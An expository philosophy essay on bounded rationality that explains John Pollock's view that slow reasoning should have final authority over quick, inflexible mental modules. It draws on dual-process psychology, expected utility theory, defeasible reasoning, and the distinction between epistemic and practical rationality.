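# Rationality as the Rule of Reasoning over Fast Mental Modules: Belief, Action and the Limits of Bounded Agents

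## Why is rationality hard to define for an agent with limited time?

Rationality is the quality of believing and acting as one has good reason to. Philosophers, economists and psychologists have tried to define this more precisely, but many of their definitions suit a thinker with unlimited time for every question. Every actual thinker, whether a person, an animal or a computer program, is a bounded agent, with limited time, memory, information and computing power, and it is far from obvious what it would mean for such an agent to be rational. John Pollock, a philosopher who tried to build an artificial person, proposed that an agent is rational when its slow reasoning can overrule its quick mental modules. The appeal of this idea is easiest to see in a case where slow reasoning has no chance to operate.

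A woman is driving along a residential street at 50 kilometres an hour when something low and pale comes out between two parked cars. She brakes before she has worked anything out. It turns out to be a plastic bag. Was it rational to brake?

The driver's braking seems rational, since what she braked for might have been a child and braking would do little harm. But she braked without considering these or any other reasons, and if you asked her afterwards, she would have to make up her reasoning on the spot. Herbert Simon's *From substantive to procedural rationality* calls behaviour substantively rational when it suits the agent's goals in the circumstances, and procedurally rational when it comes from appropriate deliberation. Simon adds that psychologists, who mostly care about the procedure, tend to call behaviour "irrational" when it is an impulsive response without enough thought. So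 the driver's braking was substantively rational but not procedurally rational.

Perhaps a driver who brakes by reflex is acting neither rationally nor irrationally, like someone who sneezes. Rysiew (2008), in *Rationality Disputes*, allows for calling beliefs "arational" when they do not rest on general rules of inference, good or bad. The category seems to fit reflexive braking too, though slightly uncomfortably, because we criticise drivers for their reflexes and train them to have better ones, which nobody does with sneezes.

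We can also assess the driver's belief and her action separately. She came to believe, or half-believe, that something solid was in the road, and she acted on it. She might have mistaken the bag for a child and then acted sensibly on her mistake, or she might have seen that it was a bag and stamped on the brake anyway. Philosophers distinguish epistemic rationality, which concerns what one believes, from practical rationality, which concerns what one wants, plans and does.

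### Fast and slow thinking

With a minute to spare, the driver could have reasoned that the shape was too light for a child and moved with the wind, so it was probably a bag. She could then have concluded that, with a van close behind, it was better to ease off than to stop dead. Reasoning here means slow, step-by-step thought in which each belief or decision rests on earlier ones. Instead, a fast module moved her foot. A fast module is a quick, inflexible process that produces a belief, a desire or an action without showing its steps. A heuristic, by contrast, is a rule of thumb that uses only part of the available information or inference, such as "if anything moves into the road, brake". A fast module may use a heuristic, but people also apply heuristics slowly and on purpose, like the shopper who always buys the second-cheapest wine.

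Psychologists draw a contrast that looks much the same. In *Advancing theorizing about fast and slow thinking*, De Neys (2023) describes it as a contrast between fast, effortless thinking and slower thinking that takes more effort, often called "System 1" and "System 2". Over the years, researchers added many other properties to each. Fast thinking was supposed to be unconscious, associative, parallel and prone to bias, while slow thinking was supposed to be conscious, rule-based, serial and correct.

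Evans and Stanovich, who are among the main defenders of the contrast, gave up most of that list in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition* (2013). They treat speed, consciousness, bias and the rest as typical features of the two kinds of process, which appear under some conditions and not others. On their account, slow thinking is defined by two features. It draws on working memory (the small store that holds what people are currently thinking about), and it keeps suppositions separate from beliefs, so that someone can ask "what if I swerved?" without coming to believe that they have swerved. The defining feature of fast processes is autonomy. In *Rationality, Bias, Politics, and AI*, an interview for Beautiful Minds, Keith Stanovich explains that such a process has to run when something triggers it and does not depend on input from high-level control systems. This describes the driver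 well, since she braked without deciding to and could hardly have decided not to.

A process can be autonomous whatever its origin or quality. Stanovich counts rules that people have practised until they became automatic among the fast processes, and he holds that the vast majority of fast outputs are quite rational. The driver's braking is presumably an example, since in her first week at the wheel she had to think about which pedal was which. He claims only that in some important situations the fast answer is wrong and reasoning has to override it by blocking or replacing it.

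Critics dispute the contrast for different reasons. Melnikoff and Bargh (2018), in *The Insidious Number Two*, argue that nobody has shown that the listed properties occur together. They also argue that a single defining feature doesn't solve the problem. If autonomy goes with no other property, knowing that a process is autonomous lets you predict nothing about it, and in their view a theory that predicts nothing is not a theory. This objection seems right, but it is much stronger against some versions of the view than others. Evans and Stanovich do predict when the other properties will accompany the defining one. For instance, the people who get the standard correct answer on problems that demand difficult abstract reasoning tend to be more intelligent. Evans and Stanovich predict that this link will mostly disappear when a realistic setting offers an easy route to the answer, and they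 report that it does.

Other critics think that fast and slow thinking differ only in degree. De Neys reviewed this debate in *On Dual- and Single-Process Models of Thinking* (2021) and concluded that there is currently no good evidence to settle it either way. Thompson (2013) complicates the distinction in *Why It Matters*, pointing out that a trigger may start slow thinking automatically too, although slow thinking, unlike fast thinking, needs working memory to finish.

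Defining rationality requires weaker assumptions than the ones psychologists dispute. We need only assume that some mental processes run without central control and that reasoning, given time, sometimes rejects their outputs. Both could be true even if mental processes lie on a continuum, although it would then be harder to say whether reasoning or a process outside central control had determined the result in a given case.

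### The Standard Picture

The usual account of how the driver could have got it right is called the Standard Picture. It holds that to be rational is to reason in accordance with principles based on logic and probability theory. *Reason and Rationality* (Samuels, Stich and Faucher, 1999) takes both the name and the definition from the philosopher Edward Stein, and its version also includes decision theory, the mathematical theory of choice.

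In probability theory, for example, two things together can never be more likely than one of them alone. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described a woman named Linda, a former philosophy student with strong views on discrimination, and asked people to rank statements about her by probability. Samuels and colleagues report that 89% of those without statistical training ranked "bank teller and active feminist" above "bank teller", as did 85% of a group of Stanford graduate students in decision science who had that training. On the Standard Picture, this ranking is an error even if it feels natural.

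For action the central rule is to maximise expected utility. The expected utility of an act is the sum, over its possible outcomes, of each outcome's probability times its utility, where utility is a number for how good the outcome would be for the agent:

EU(act) = Σ P(outcome | act) × U(outcome)

Suppose there is one chance in ten that the shape is a child. Let the utility be −1,000 for hitting a child, 0 for driving over a bag, and −1 for braking, because of the jolt and the van behind. Driving on then has an expected utility of 0.1 × (−1,000) + 0.9 × 0 = −100. Braking has a utility of −1, so she should brake.

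The standard rule of rational choice is to maximise expected utility rather than expected money. *Rethinking Rationality* (Pothos and Pleskac, 2022) explains why with a gambler named Alice, who can bet everything she owns on a fair coin toss. Heads wins her three times that sum, and tails loses her all of it. Her average gain equals her whole fortune (half of three times her fortune, minus half of her fortune), so maximising expected money means taking the bet. It also means continuing to play, and if she does she will eventually be ruined. In the eighteenth century, Daniel Bernoulli proposed counting what money is worth to the person, with each further coin worth a little less than the one before. Two centuries later, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out a few conditions on an agent's preferences and proved that an agent who meets them chooses as if maximising expected utility.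 These conditions require the agent's preferences to fit together but don't dictate what the agent should want.

The picture has the advantage of giving fairly precise standards. As Samuels and colleagues note, it also captures the old idea that the norms of reason are the same for every possible thinker. The difficulty starts with this idea.

### What a second of thought costs

A car at 50 kilometres an hour covers nearly 14 metres every second. Let the driver stop to think for one second, and be generous about it: at the end of the second she knows for certain whether the thing is a bag or a child, and does what is best. But if it is a child, say there is an even chance that the second has made her too late. The expected utility of thinking first is then

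0.1 × (0.5 × (−1,000) + 0.5 × (−1)) + 0.9 × 0 ≈ −50

which is fifty times worse than just hitting the brake. With these numbers the second of perfect thought is worth taking only if the risk that it comes too late is below about 1%.

A defender of the Standard Picture can reply that this is no objection, because the calculation itself used expected utility. It counted the time spent thinking among the consequences and came out in favour of the reflex, as we wanted. This is a good reply about what the driver should do, but a much weaker one about how she should reason, because the new calculation is longer than the original, which she already had no time for. Deciding whether to do the new calculation would take time too. The theory can therefore justify her braking afterwards, but it is hard to see how she could have used it to decide to brake.

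Simon had made the general complaint decades earlier, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955). The classical rules, he noted, require a chooser to have a definite value for every possible outcome, a complete ranking of outcomes, and either certainty about what each act would lead to or definite probabilities. He remarked that this scheme has no room for "unanticipated consequences", and he saw "a complete lack of evidence" that people facing choices of any complexity do these computations, or could. He used chess as an illustration. In the middle of a game, there are about 10²⁴ legal ways to play the next eight moves by each player. A player who checked a million of them every second would need some thirty billion years. When Simon tried a simpler procedure on two actual positions, looking only for a line that led to a clearly won game, he had fewer than 100 variations to examine.

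Simon proposed that an agent's limits belong in the definition of what is rational for it, which goes further than saying that people fall short of rationality because they are slow. Everyone already agrees that an organism's top speed restricts its options, and no one calls an animal irrational for failing to run faster than it can. Simon suggested treating computing capacity the same way, as part of the circumstances, even though it is internal to the agent. In *From substantive to procedural rationality*, Simon concluded that there is no point in prescribing a best answer when no procedure can find it with an acceptable amount of work. The standard example is the travelling salesman who wants the shortest round trip through a list of cities. Twenty cities already allow about 60 million billion different tours, and each further city multiplies the number.

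Philosophers reach a similar conclusion from the principle that "ought" implies "can". If you cannot do something, it is not true that you ought to do it. Samuels and colleagues take this to be the most plausible reason for tailoring standards to the reasoner, and their reaction to one experiment shows its appeal. Tversky and Kahneman gave people five seconds to estimate the product 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and gave others the same numbers in ascending order. The median guess was 2,250 for the descending order and 512 for the ascending order, while the correct answer is 40,320. Samuels and colleagues find it hard to see any serious worry about human rationality in this, given the time limit. They are much more disturbed by another experiment, where lack of time seems a poor excuse for the result. People watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number and then estimated what percentage of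 United Nations members were African countries. The median estimate was 45% among those who had seen 65, and 25% among those who had seen 10.

An agent's limits excuse some failures of reasoning but not others. Samuels and colleagues point out that even if nobody can keep all their beliefs consistent, people are not therefore free to ignore the rules of probability in the Linda problem, where they are well able to follow them. The same point seems to extend to an agent's habits and blind spots, which are also facts about it. If every one of them counts as a limit, then whatever the agent does is the best it could have done, and nothing it does can be called irrational.

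To judge whether the driver is rational, we first have to decide what to judge. We could judge her results, meaning whether braking like this tends to get her what she wants on the streets where she drives, or her coherence, meaning whether her beliefs and preferences fit together. Pothos and Pleskac sort existing theories of rationality into roughly these two families. We could also judge her control, which is where Pollock's definition belongs. Suppose she learns that bags blow out of the same skip every windy afternoon, and concludes that braking hard there, with a van behind her, is the greater risk. Her control then depends on whether that conclusion comes to change how she brakes. Whichever we choose, we still have to decide how good the results, or how complete the coherence or control, must be, and whether an agent with a few seconds and a small working memory could ever meet that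 standard.

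## What does it mean for reasoning to have the last word over fast modules?

For Pollock, the driver has the right kind of control if her reasoning, given time, overrides her fast modules wherever they disagree. This arrangement is the supremacy of reasoning. Pollock still thought no agent could do without fast modules.

### Why fast modules are quick and inflexible

Pollock called fast mental modules "Q&I modules", short for "quick and inflexible". In *The Architecture of Epistemic Cognition*, a chapter of a book he drafted under the title *Rational Cognition*, he points out that people have a built-in mechanism that estimates trajectories very quickly, so they don't need a pocket calculator to catch a baseball or get out of the way of a bus.

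Fast modules get part of their speed from parallel processing. The brain's individual parts are slow, but many of them working at once can still produce a quick result. Reasoning can make little use of this, because each step has to wait for earlier ones. The rest of the modules' speed comes from assumptions about the environment. The module for catching balls runs a fixed computation based on the assumption that nothing will interfere with the ball's flight, so it spends no time on branches, birds or other players.

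The same assumption makes the module inflexible. If the ball is about to hit a telephone pole, the module is no use until the ball has bounced and the fielder can see its new direction. By reasoning, she could take the pole into account in advance and estimate where the ball would land, but she would probably be too slow to finish before it landed.

Fast modules guide our limbs, but Pollock thought that they also carry out most everyday inductive and probabilistic inference, citing Tversky and Kahneman. His lecture slides, *Rational Agents*, list "the familiarity heuristic" next to catching a baseball. Other modules produce desires and feelings. Hitchcock (1999), in *John L. Pollock's theory of rationality*, gives examples from Pollock's book *Cognitive Carpentry* (1995), including emotions like embarrassment and indignation, and the desire to avoid pain. These processes have little in common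 except that they are fast and people cannot watch them work, which is why Pollock calls them black boxes.

### What reasoning is for

Reasoning is slow, but in principle it can deal with any kind of situation. For Pollock, it handles cases that no module covers, such as choosing between two pension schemes, and it also monitors the modules' output and overrides it when necessary. He pictures a rational agent as "a bundle of Q&I modules with reasoning sitting on top".

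People still rely on the modules for much of what they do each day. According to *The Architecture of Epistemic Cognition*, they accept a module's output unless they have an explicit reason not to. The output therefore takes effect without prior approval from reasoning. An agent that waited for approval would not survive long. Hitchcock notes that someone who had to stop and think after touching something very hot would be severely burned before finishing the thought.

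An agent could also have modules and no reasoning at all, and Pollock suspected that many moderately sophisticated animals are like this. He demands supremacy only of agents that have both. For them, Hitchcock reports three definitions from *Cognitive Carpentry* (pages 8–12):

- A fully epistemically rational agent gives reasoning ultimate priority over fast modules in forming its beliefs.
- A fully practically rational agent gives reasoning the same ultimate priority in directing its actions.
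- A fully rational agent is both fully epistemically rational and fully practically rational.

Pollock thought that people come closer to the first of these ideals than to the second.

Hitchcock gives priority to "rationality", by which he means slow, flexible thinking. The choice of word matters a little, because the definitions presumably assume that the reasoning is competent. If any reasoning would do, however bad, a man who based all his considered conclusions on astrology would be fully rational as long as they always prevailed over his hunches. Pollock can hardly have meant this. In *The Architecture of Epistemic Cognition* he calls the control of reasoning over modules "one characteristic of rationality", and he holds that reasoning has its own norms to meet.

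### "Given time"

Pollock says that reasoning must provide "the court of last appeal", so that an agent with time to reason will follow its reasoning wherever this differs from what its modules produce.

Without this condition, the driver who brakes before she has thought would fail the test. The condition allows her to brake by reflex every time and still be fully rational, so long as she would have eased off given a minute to work out that the shape was a bag. To tell whether someone is fully rational, we need to know what would happen if her reasoning reached a different conclusion in time, not how often she reasons or is right.

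The condition also leaves a gap. Imagine an agent that has all afternoon to think but never does. It never breaks the rule, because its reasoning reaches no conclusions that could conflict with its modules. Yet it would be very odd to call this agent fully rational. Requiring an agent to monitor its modules seems to close the gap, since this one never checks them, but then we need to know how much monitoring is enough.

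### The design stance

Pollock's main argument that reasoning should prevail over the modules treats rationality as the solution to an engineering problem. Philosophers usually test theories of rationality against their intuitions about examples. In *Rational Cognition* Pollock grants that this has had notable successes, but he asks what would be wrong with an agent that worked differently. He takes what Daniel Dennett calls the "design stance": he imagines building an agent that has beliefs about its surroundings, likes or dislikes its situation, and acts to make the world more to its liking, and he asks what such an agent would need. He had already argued in *The Phylogeny of Rationality* (1993) that much of the structure of rationality is the only apparent solution to problems that the agent's designer would meet.

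Hitchcock explains why Pollock needs this argument. Pollock also describes the ways of reasoning that people in fact know, much as someone might explain that turning a car's steering wheel to the left makes the car go left. Such a description can be accurate without showing whether a steering wheel is a good way to steer. Evolution also left us with the appendix, so we can't assume that it has made human reasoning as good as it could be.

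The argument for the supremacy of reasoning is roughly as follows. If the designer uses only modules, the agent will be quick but will go wrong whenever one of their assumptions fails. If she uses only reasoning, the agent will be too slow to avoid burning its hand. So she uses both, and has to decide which prevails when they disagree. A module can't detect that one of its fixed assumptions has failed, whereas reasoning can take the telephone pole into account. If the module's output prevailed anyway, the agent would gain nothing from the time it spent on monitoring, so the designer should let reasoning prevail.

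This argument is good for the cases it describes, where reasoning has picked up something the module left out. It gives much less support to reasoning that disagrees with a module only because the reasoning contains a mistake.

The best design also depends on what the agent is for. A designer might want an agent that survives, or one that spreads its genes, and the designer of a kamikaze robot wants neither. Pollock argues, however, that much the same abilities, such as long-range planning and a sophisticated way of representing the world, help with a wide range of goals in a complex and uncooperative environment. He calls the resulting standard "generic" rationality, and an agent could meet it without thinking exactly as people do. For example, people find it unnatural at first to argue "if P then Q; not Q; so not P", but a robot that argued this way from the start would be no less rational.

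### What introspection can reach

Pollock also has an argument about which mental processes we can judge as rational or irrational. He remarks in *Rational Cognition* that someone who sees pink elephants may be ill or drunk, but is not irrational for seeing them. Why do we judge people's reasoning this way and not their eyesight?

Pollock's answer starts from skills. A tennis player can feel mid-swing that her racket is too low and correct it, even if she could never write down the rules of a good swing. Pollock thinks we know how to reason in the same way, except that much of this knowledge is probably innate. We can tell, though not with complete reliability, when we have departed from it. In *Epistemology* he adds that people who notice such a departure are moved to correct it. But nobody can monitor their own visual processing like this, so we can only describe how it works, and there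 seems to be no point in saying that it ought to follow certain norms.

A fast module is neither rational nor irrational by this test. But we can introspect on our reasoning and on how it interacts with the modules. The driver can notice that she is still treating the shape as a child even though she has concluded that it is a bag. So there can be norms about what she should do next, and Pollock's norm is that her reasoning should override the module.

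This gives a gentler verdict on the Linda problem than the Standard Picture does. If a module produced the usual wrong ranking, that first impression was not irrational, though it would be irrational to stick to it after seeing why it must be wrong. Pollock takes a similar view of the psychologist Peter Wason's card puzzle. Four cards lie on a table. Two are face down, one with a red back and one with a black back, and two are face up, a spade and a diamond. People are asked which cards they must turn over to test whether all the red-backed cards are diamonds, and most pick the red back and the diamond. But the diamond cannot refute the claim, whatever the colour of its back, while the spade refutes it if its back is red. Pollock is not convinced that the mistake is irrational. He points out that people recognise it once someone explains it, which suggests that they knew how to solve the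 problem but failed to apply what they knew.

However, the argument from introspection shows at most that there can be norms about how reasoning and modules interact, which is less than Pollock needs. "Always go with your first impression" would also be such a norm, and people could monitor whether they were following it. We still need the argument from design to show that reasoning should have the last word.

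### How reasoning overrules a module

If modules are black boxes, reasoning has to overrule them without inspecting how they reached their outputs. Pollock's theory of defeasible reasoning shows how this is possible. Unlike a deductive argument, whose premises guarantee its conclusion if they are true, a defeasible reason gives support that further information can cancel. Pollock recalls in *Epistemology* that he decided good reasons need not be deductive in high school, after rediscovering the problem of how past cases can justify beliefs about new ones. Agents need defeasible reasons because, as he says in *OSCAR*, a paper about his program for an artificial agent, they have to function while ignorant of most matters of fact.

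Suppose a vase looks red to you. For Pollock this is a defeasible reason to believe that it is red, and you normally form the belief without giving any thought to how the vase looks. Information that cancels a reason is called a defeater, and there are two main kinds:

- A rebutting defeater is a reason to think that the conclusion is false. The potter tells you that she glazed the vase white.
- An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that your original reason supports the conclusion in this case. You notice that a red lamp is shining on the vase.

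The lamp means that you should stop relying on how the vase looks. It isn't evidence that the vase is white, since a red vase would look red under it too. Unless you know something else about the vase's colour, you should have no opinion about it. If you find out that the lamp was off all along, you can go back to trusting your eyes.

As an example of the rules we follow, *The Architecture of Epistemic Cognition* gives one that permits you to believe that a thing is red if it looks red and you have no reason to think it isn't. Taken literally, this rule still lets you believe that a vase is red when you see it under a red lamp, because the lamp gives you no reason to think it isn't red. But Pollock says in the same chapter that coloured light defeats the inference, so the rule needs another clause about undercutting defeaters.

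Reasons can also be evenly matched. In an example from *Rational Cognition*, Jones tells you that it is raining, and Smith, whom you trust just as much, tells you that it is not. Pollock thinks you should believe neither until you learn more.

The vase example extends to fast modules in general, because people also accept a module's output unless they have a reason not to. The fielder who sees a telephone pole in the ball's path has an undercutting defeater for her sense of where the ball will land. She can distrust that sense without knowing how she arrived at it or having a better estimate, though she still needs an estimate to catch the ball. Overriding a module is therefore much easier than it might seem, since finding a reason to distrust its output often takes less work than finding the right answer.

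Pollock also gives a version with probabilities, which applies to any module whose record we know. Let F and G be properties, and let c be a particular thing:

- If c is a G, and prob(F | G) is above 0.5, this is a defeasible reason to believe that c is an F. The higher the probability, the stronger the reason.
- If c is also an H, and prob(F | G and H) is lower than prob(F | G), this is an undercutting defeater for that reason.

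He restricts F, G and H to exclude artificial properties. Let G be "an answer from this module", F be "correct", and H be some warning sign. The module's good record is a reason to accept its next answer. A warning sign undercuts this reason if the module does worse when the sign is present.

### When does monitoring pay?

An invented example shows the value of this. An agent faces 100 decisions and earns 10 points for each correct answer. Its module gets 72 of the 80 ordinary decisions right but only 8 of the 20 that carry a warning sign, for a total of 80. Reasoning gets 90% of either kind right, but the agent loses 2 points each time it reasons.

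| Policy | Correct answers | Points for answers | Cost of reasoning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Module alone | 80 | 800 | 0 | 800 |
| Reasoning every time | 90 | 900 | 200 | 700 |
| Reasoning only on a warning sign | 90 | 900 | 40 | 860 |

Constant reasoning scores lowest, although it gets ten more answers right than the module alone. Each use of reasoning takes 2 points off the score, so it improves the average score only where it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 20 percentage points. In ordinary cases it doesn't raise the chance at all, because the module is already right 90% of the time, and the agent loses 160 points by reasoning about them. When there is a warning sign, reasoning raises the chance from 40% to 90%, which adds 5 points on average before the 2-point deduction.

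The table doesn't deduct any points for looking for warning signs, which the agent has to do in all 100 cases. The best policy beats the module alone by 60 points, so monitoring is worthwhile if it takes away less than 0.6 points per case. Mistakes in monitoring reduce this margin. If the agent misses half of the warning signs, it gains only 30 points, so monitoring must take away less than 0.3 points per case to be worthwhile. If it sees warning signs in ordinary cases, each false alarm loses 2 points, so thirty of them cancel the 60-point gain.

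The figures are made up, and other figures would favour other policies. If the module were right in 70% or more of the cases with a warning sign, reasoning about them would gain nothing. But the example suggests that an agent should monitor its modules as far as the benefit outweighs the effort. It also reveals a difficulty for Pollock, who assigns monitoring to reasoning. In this example monitoring has to take less than a third as much effort as a single use of reasoning, so the agent cannot monitor by thinking each case through. Something quicker, which may well be another fast module, has to pick out the cases that deserve thought.

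### How much control does reasoning need?

Pollock's language leaves room for three readings of supremacy, which ask for very different amounts of control.

On the most demanding reading, reasoning has the last word only if it examines every module's output before the agent relies on it. A few of Pollock's phrases suggest this reading. *The Architecture of Epistemic Cognition* gives reasoning "total overall control" and the task of riding herd on the modules. But the same chapter has people accepting what their modules produce unless they have a reason not to, which is incompatible with checking everything first. It also argues against such constant supervision. We direct our thinking by more thinking, so if we had to direct all of it explicitly, we would have to direct the directing as well, and so on without end. Pollock concludes that there must be a limit to how much of our own thinking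 we are required to direct.

On the second reading, modules run freely, and reasoning can veto an output when it finds a reason against it. This fits the texts much better. Reasoning is then like a court of appeal, which hears only the cases brought to it but whose decision is final. "Veto" is slightly too weak a word, though, since reasoning as Pollock describes it can also replace the module's conclusion with its own and deal with cases that no module covers.

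On the third reading, reasoning has authority over which modules to trust, and when. It can settle this before a module produces any particular output. Pollock calls this kind of control reflexive cognition, meaning thinking about one's own thinking and redirecting it. Someone who has learned that colour vision is unreliable under coloured lights can apply the lesson whenever such lights turn up. Pollock's other examples concern reasoning itself. He thinks most people who consciously avoid the gambler's fallacy (the belief that a run of heads makes tails more likely) could not say exactly what is wrong with it, but avoid it because they know from experience that it gets them into trouble. Mathematicians hesitate to accept a long proof, even when every step looks valid, because they have learned that long proofs often contain mistakes.

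Pollock left the limits of this authority for further research. He thought it presumably undesirable for an agent to be able to make itself believe something just because it wants to. He also worried about letting agents choose what to think about, since every scholar has felt the temptation to ignore difficulties for a favourite theory. So the texts firmly support a power to veto and replace what modules produce. They also support some authority over which modules to trust.

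This authority matters most for very fast modules. When something pale comes out between the parked cars, the driver has no time to veto anything. If supremacy required only a veto when there is time for one, she would meet the requirement whether or not she braked. Her reasoning can affect her braking only beforehand. She can remember that bags blow out of that skip on windy afternoons and slow down before she reaches it, or she can practise braking more gently. If she has known about the skip for months and done neither, whether this counts against her depends on whether "given time" includes those earlier afternoons. Pollock's wording leaves this unclear. If it does include them, full rationality is much harder to achieve, since most of us have had years to think about our reflexes.

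## How does rationality in belief differ from rationality in action?

Pollock defines full rationality separately for belief and for action. Separate definitions would have little point if deciding what to believe were a case of deciding what to do, or the other way round. Pollock gives three arguments against an assumption he says has been common among artificial intelligence researchers, that agents use a single kind of rational thought to decide both what to believe and what to do.

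Epistemic and practical rationality differ in the standard they apply, rather than in whether they assess beliefs or actions. Rysiew points out that we can also ask whether a belief helps someone reach goals that have nothing to do with knowledge. Suppose a patient has one chance in five of walking again, but firmly believes that she will, and the belief gets her through months of painful exercises. Her belief is practically rational because it serves her goals well, but it isn't epistemically rational because her evidence doesn't support it.

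### Choosing what to believe

Pollock first argues against treating belief as a kind of action. To choose well, you have to take account of your circumstances, which you know about only through your beliefs. If forming a belief were a choice like any other, you would need earlier beliefs to choose it well, still earlier beliefs to choose those well, and so on without end.

A defender of the reduction could try to stop this regress by saying that modules supply our first beliefs and that we choose the rest. The driver, for example, never chose to believe that something was in the road, since a fast module gave her that belief.

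But the regress returns if the driver has to choose whether to believe that the shape is a bag. To choose, she must first conclude that believing it would be best. That conclusion is also a belief, and she reached it by reasoning. If she had to choose it as well, she would first have to conclude that choosing it would be best. At some point she must believe something because of the reasons for it, without choosing to. The argument leaves open whether people choose some of their beliefs, but it shows that they can't choose all of them, which is enough to defeat the reduction.

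### Judging and doing

The opposite reduction treats deciding what to do as working out what one should do. Pollock has more sympathy for this idea, and he thinks that people use epistemic thought even to construct their plans. But someone can conclude that she should get up and still stay in bed, so something more is needed to turn the conclusion into action.

Hitchcock, in *Pollock on Practical Reasoning*, makes the same point with an example. We can say without contradicting ourselves, "We ought to invite our friends to dinner next Saturday, but let's not." The first half is a judgement and the second is a decision, so judging that we ought to do something can't be the same as deciding to do it.

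It is less clear that this gap is unique to action. A mother may agree that all the evidence points to her son's guilt and still not believe that he did it, so she too has reached a verdict that fails to have its normal effect. I think belief and action differ in what remains to be done once the verdict does have its effect. Once the mother believes that her son is guilty, her thinking on the question is finished, but after the hosts decide to invite their friends, someone still has to phone them at a particular time. Pollock's argument is good if we take it to be about this last step.

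### Buridan's ass

The third argument is that rationality requires different responses to ties in belief and in action. Jones and Smith's conflicting reports about the rain are equally good evidence, so you should suspend judgement rather than side with either. In the medieval tale of Buridan's ass, an ass stands midway between two equally good bales of hay and starves because it cannot decide which to eat. A rational agent in its place would pick a bale at random.

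One could object that the ass has a third option, which is to eat nothing, and that this option is terrible. Suspending judgement about the rain costs very little. Perhaps a single rule, to do whatever has the highest expected value, covers both cases. Let a true belief be worth 1 point, a false belief −*w* points and no belief 0. If the probability of rain is *p*, believing that it is raining beats suspending judgement when

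*p* − *w*(1 − *p*) > 0, or in other words *p* > *w* / (1 + *w*)

If a false belief is three times as bad as a true one is good, *w* is 3, and you should believe only what is more than 75% likely. If rain is 50% likely, believing in it has an expected value of −1, so you should suspend judgement. Either bale is better for the ass than starving, so it should eat. The contrast that impressed Pollock would then come from the different stakes in the two cases rather than from two kinds of rationality.

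This objection makes belief depend on the stakes in the wrong way. In a quiz that pays for right answers and doesn't penalize wrong ones, a contestant who thinks rain and no rain equally likely should answer something, and "rain" will do. But the prize gives her no new evidence, so she has no more reason to *believe* that it is raining than she had before the quiz. Some philosophers hold that high stakes raise the amount of evidence a belief requires, but few would say that a prize can make up for having none. So Pollock's contrast still holds, although ties are only its clearest case.

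### Truths nobody wants to know

None of this refutes instrumentalism, a subtler way of unifying the two kinds of rationality. On this view, epistemic rationality is practical rationality aimed at having true beliefs and avoiding false ones. Instrumentalists claim that evidence gives us reasons only because following it is a good means to something we want. They needn't claim that we choose our beliefs one by one. Their view would explain why evidence matters without appealing to a special kind of reason.

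Thomas Kelly (2003), in *Epistemic Rationality as Instrumental Rationality*, argues against the view by pointing to truths that people have no wish to know. Some of these truths are merely boring. You may not care whether Bertrand Russell was left-handed, but if you find strong evidence that he was, you have a strong reason to believe it. A truth can also be unwelcome. Someone who plans to see a film would rather not know how it ends, but if a friend who has seen it blurts out the ending, she has a strong reason to believe him.

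Ordinary instrumental reasons depend on what you want. You have no reason to board a train because it goes to Paris if you don't want to go to Paris or anywhere on the way. But whatever the filmgoer wants, the friend's remark is a reason to believe that the butler did it.

The instrumentalist could claim that everyone wants the truth on every subject, but the filmgoer plainly doesn't. Crediting her with a more modest wish to avoid false beliefs doesn't help either, because she could satisfy it by having no opinion about the ending.

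A better reply treats the habit of following the evidence, rather than each single belief, as the means to the agent's goals. Nobody can tell in advance which truths will turn out to matter, so the habit will serve an agent with almost any goals, even though some of the beliefs it produces are useless or annoying. This is quite close to Pollock's own argument from design, on which the same abilities help with a wide range of goals. He even says that all epistemic thought would count as practical on a generous enough view of the connections between belief and action, because presumably the whole point of forming beliefs is to help us decide how to act.

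This is a plausible account of why an agent should have the habit. It works less well for the filmgoer, who knows that her case is an exception. If she could take a harmless pill to forget what her friend said, taking it might be sensible. But if she remembers the remark, trusts her friend, and still has no view about how the film ends, something is wrong with her beliefs, even if she is better off this way. Goals can explain why a designer would build an agent to follow evidence, but once the agent exists, what it should believe depends on its evidence, not on its goals.

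### Liking one's situation

Action depends on goals, so we need to know where the goals come from and whether we can criticize them by reasoning. In the oldest model of practical thought, which Hitchcock traces to Aristotle, a person starts with a desire for some end and uses beliefs to find the means. The philosopher Michael Bratman added intentions, which commit a person to a plan for the future and so rule out some later options. Pollock added likings and treated them as the most basic of these states.

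To show that desires can't be the starting point, Pollock, in *Evaluative Cognition*, describes a woman who strongly desires to travel abroad because she thinks she would enjoy it. When she goes, the flights bore her, she hates the food, and being surrounded by strangers speaking a foreign language frightens her. If she still had the desire after that, we would think her irrational. She made two different mistakes when she imagined travelling. She forgot about the long flights, and she thought about the food but wrongly expected to like it.

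So we judge desires by likings. For Pollock, the final test is situation-liking, a feeling of satisfaction with one's situation as a whole that is stronger or weaker at different times. A liking for some feature of a situation, such as eating Greek food, is what he calls a feature-liking. Feature-likings aren't the final test because people can get these wrong too. The traveller might go abroad for years, enjoy none of it, and still sincerely say that she really likes foreign travel, because she hasn't yet noticed that it always makes her miserable.

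The unpublished draft *Liking versus Wanting* starts from evidence, much of it from the neuroscientist Kent Berridge and his colleagues, that wanting and liking can separate. That evidence doesn't establish that liking should have authority over wanting, which is a claim about rationality. Williams (2023), in *Affect, desire and interpretation*, also argues for rational connections between how good or bad something feels and how strongly a person desires it.

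Situation-liking must instead be measured by how much a person would like their situation if they knew the truth about it. Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give you any experiences you chose while you forgot that you were inside it. Pollock would like to construct a unified theory of physics, and the machine could make him believe he had. He would be very content, but he doesn't regard this as a reason to get in.

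### Why an agent needs goals at all

Even if liking one's situation is what ultimately matters, Pollock argues that an agent needs desires and feature-likings because there are far too many possible situations to work out directly which course of action would lead to the most likable ones. If only 300 yes-or-no facts affected what an agent should do, there would be 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations, or about 10⁹⁰. He compares this with an estimated 10⁷⁸ elementary particles in the universe.

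An agent can store much less if it keeps a number for each feature that it likes or dislikes and adds them up. The value of two features together is usually the sum of their separate values, so the agent needs an extra entry only for exceptions, such as Pollock's example of vanilla ice cream straight after a dill pickle. Goals also save work, because an agent that starts from a goal can look for plans that would achieve it, which is much quicker than generating plans at random and evaluating each one.

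To compare plans, the agent works out the expected likability of each. This has the same form as expected utility, with liking in place of utility:

EL(plan) = Σ P(outcome | plan) × L(outcome)

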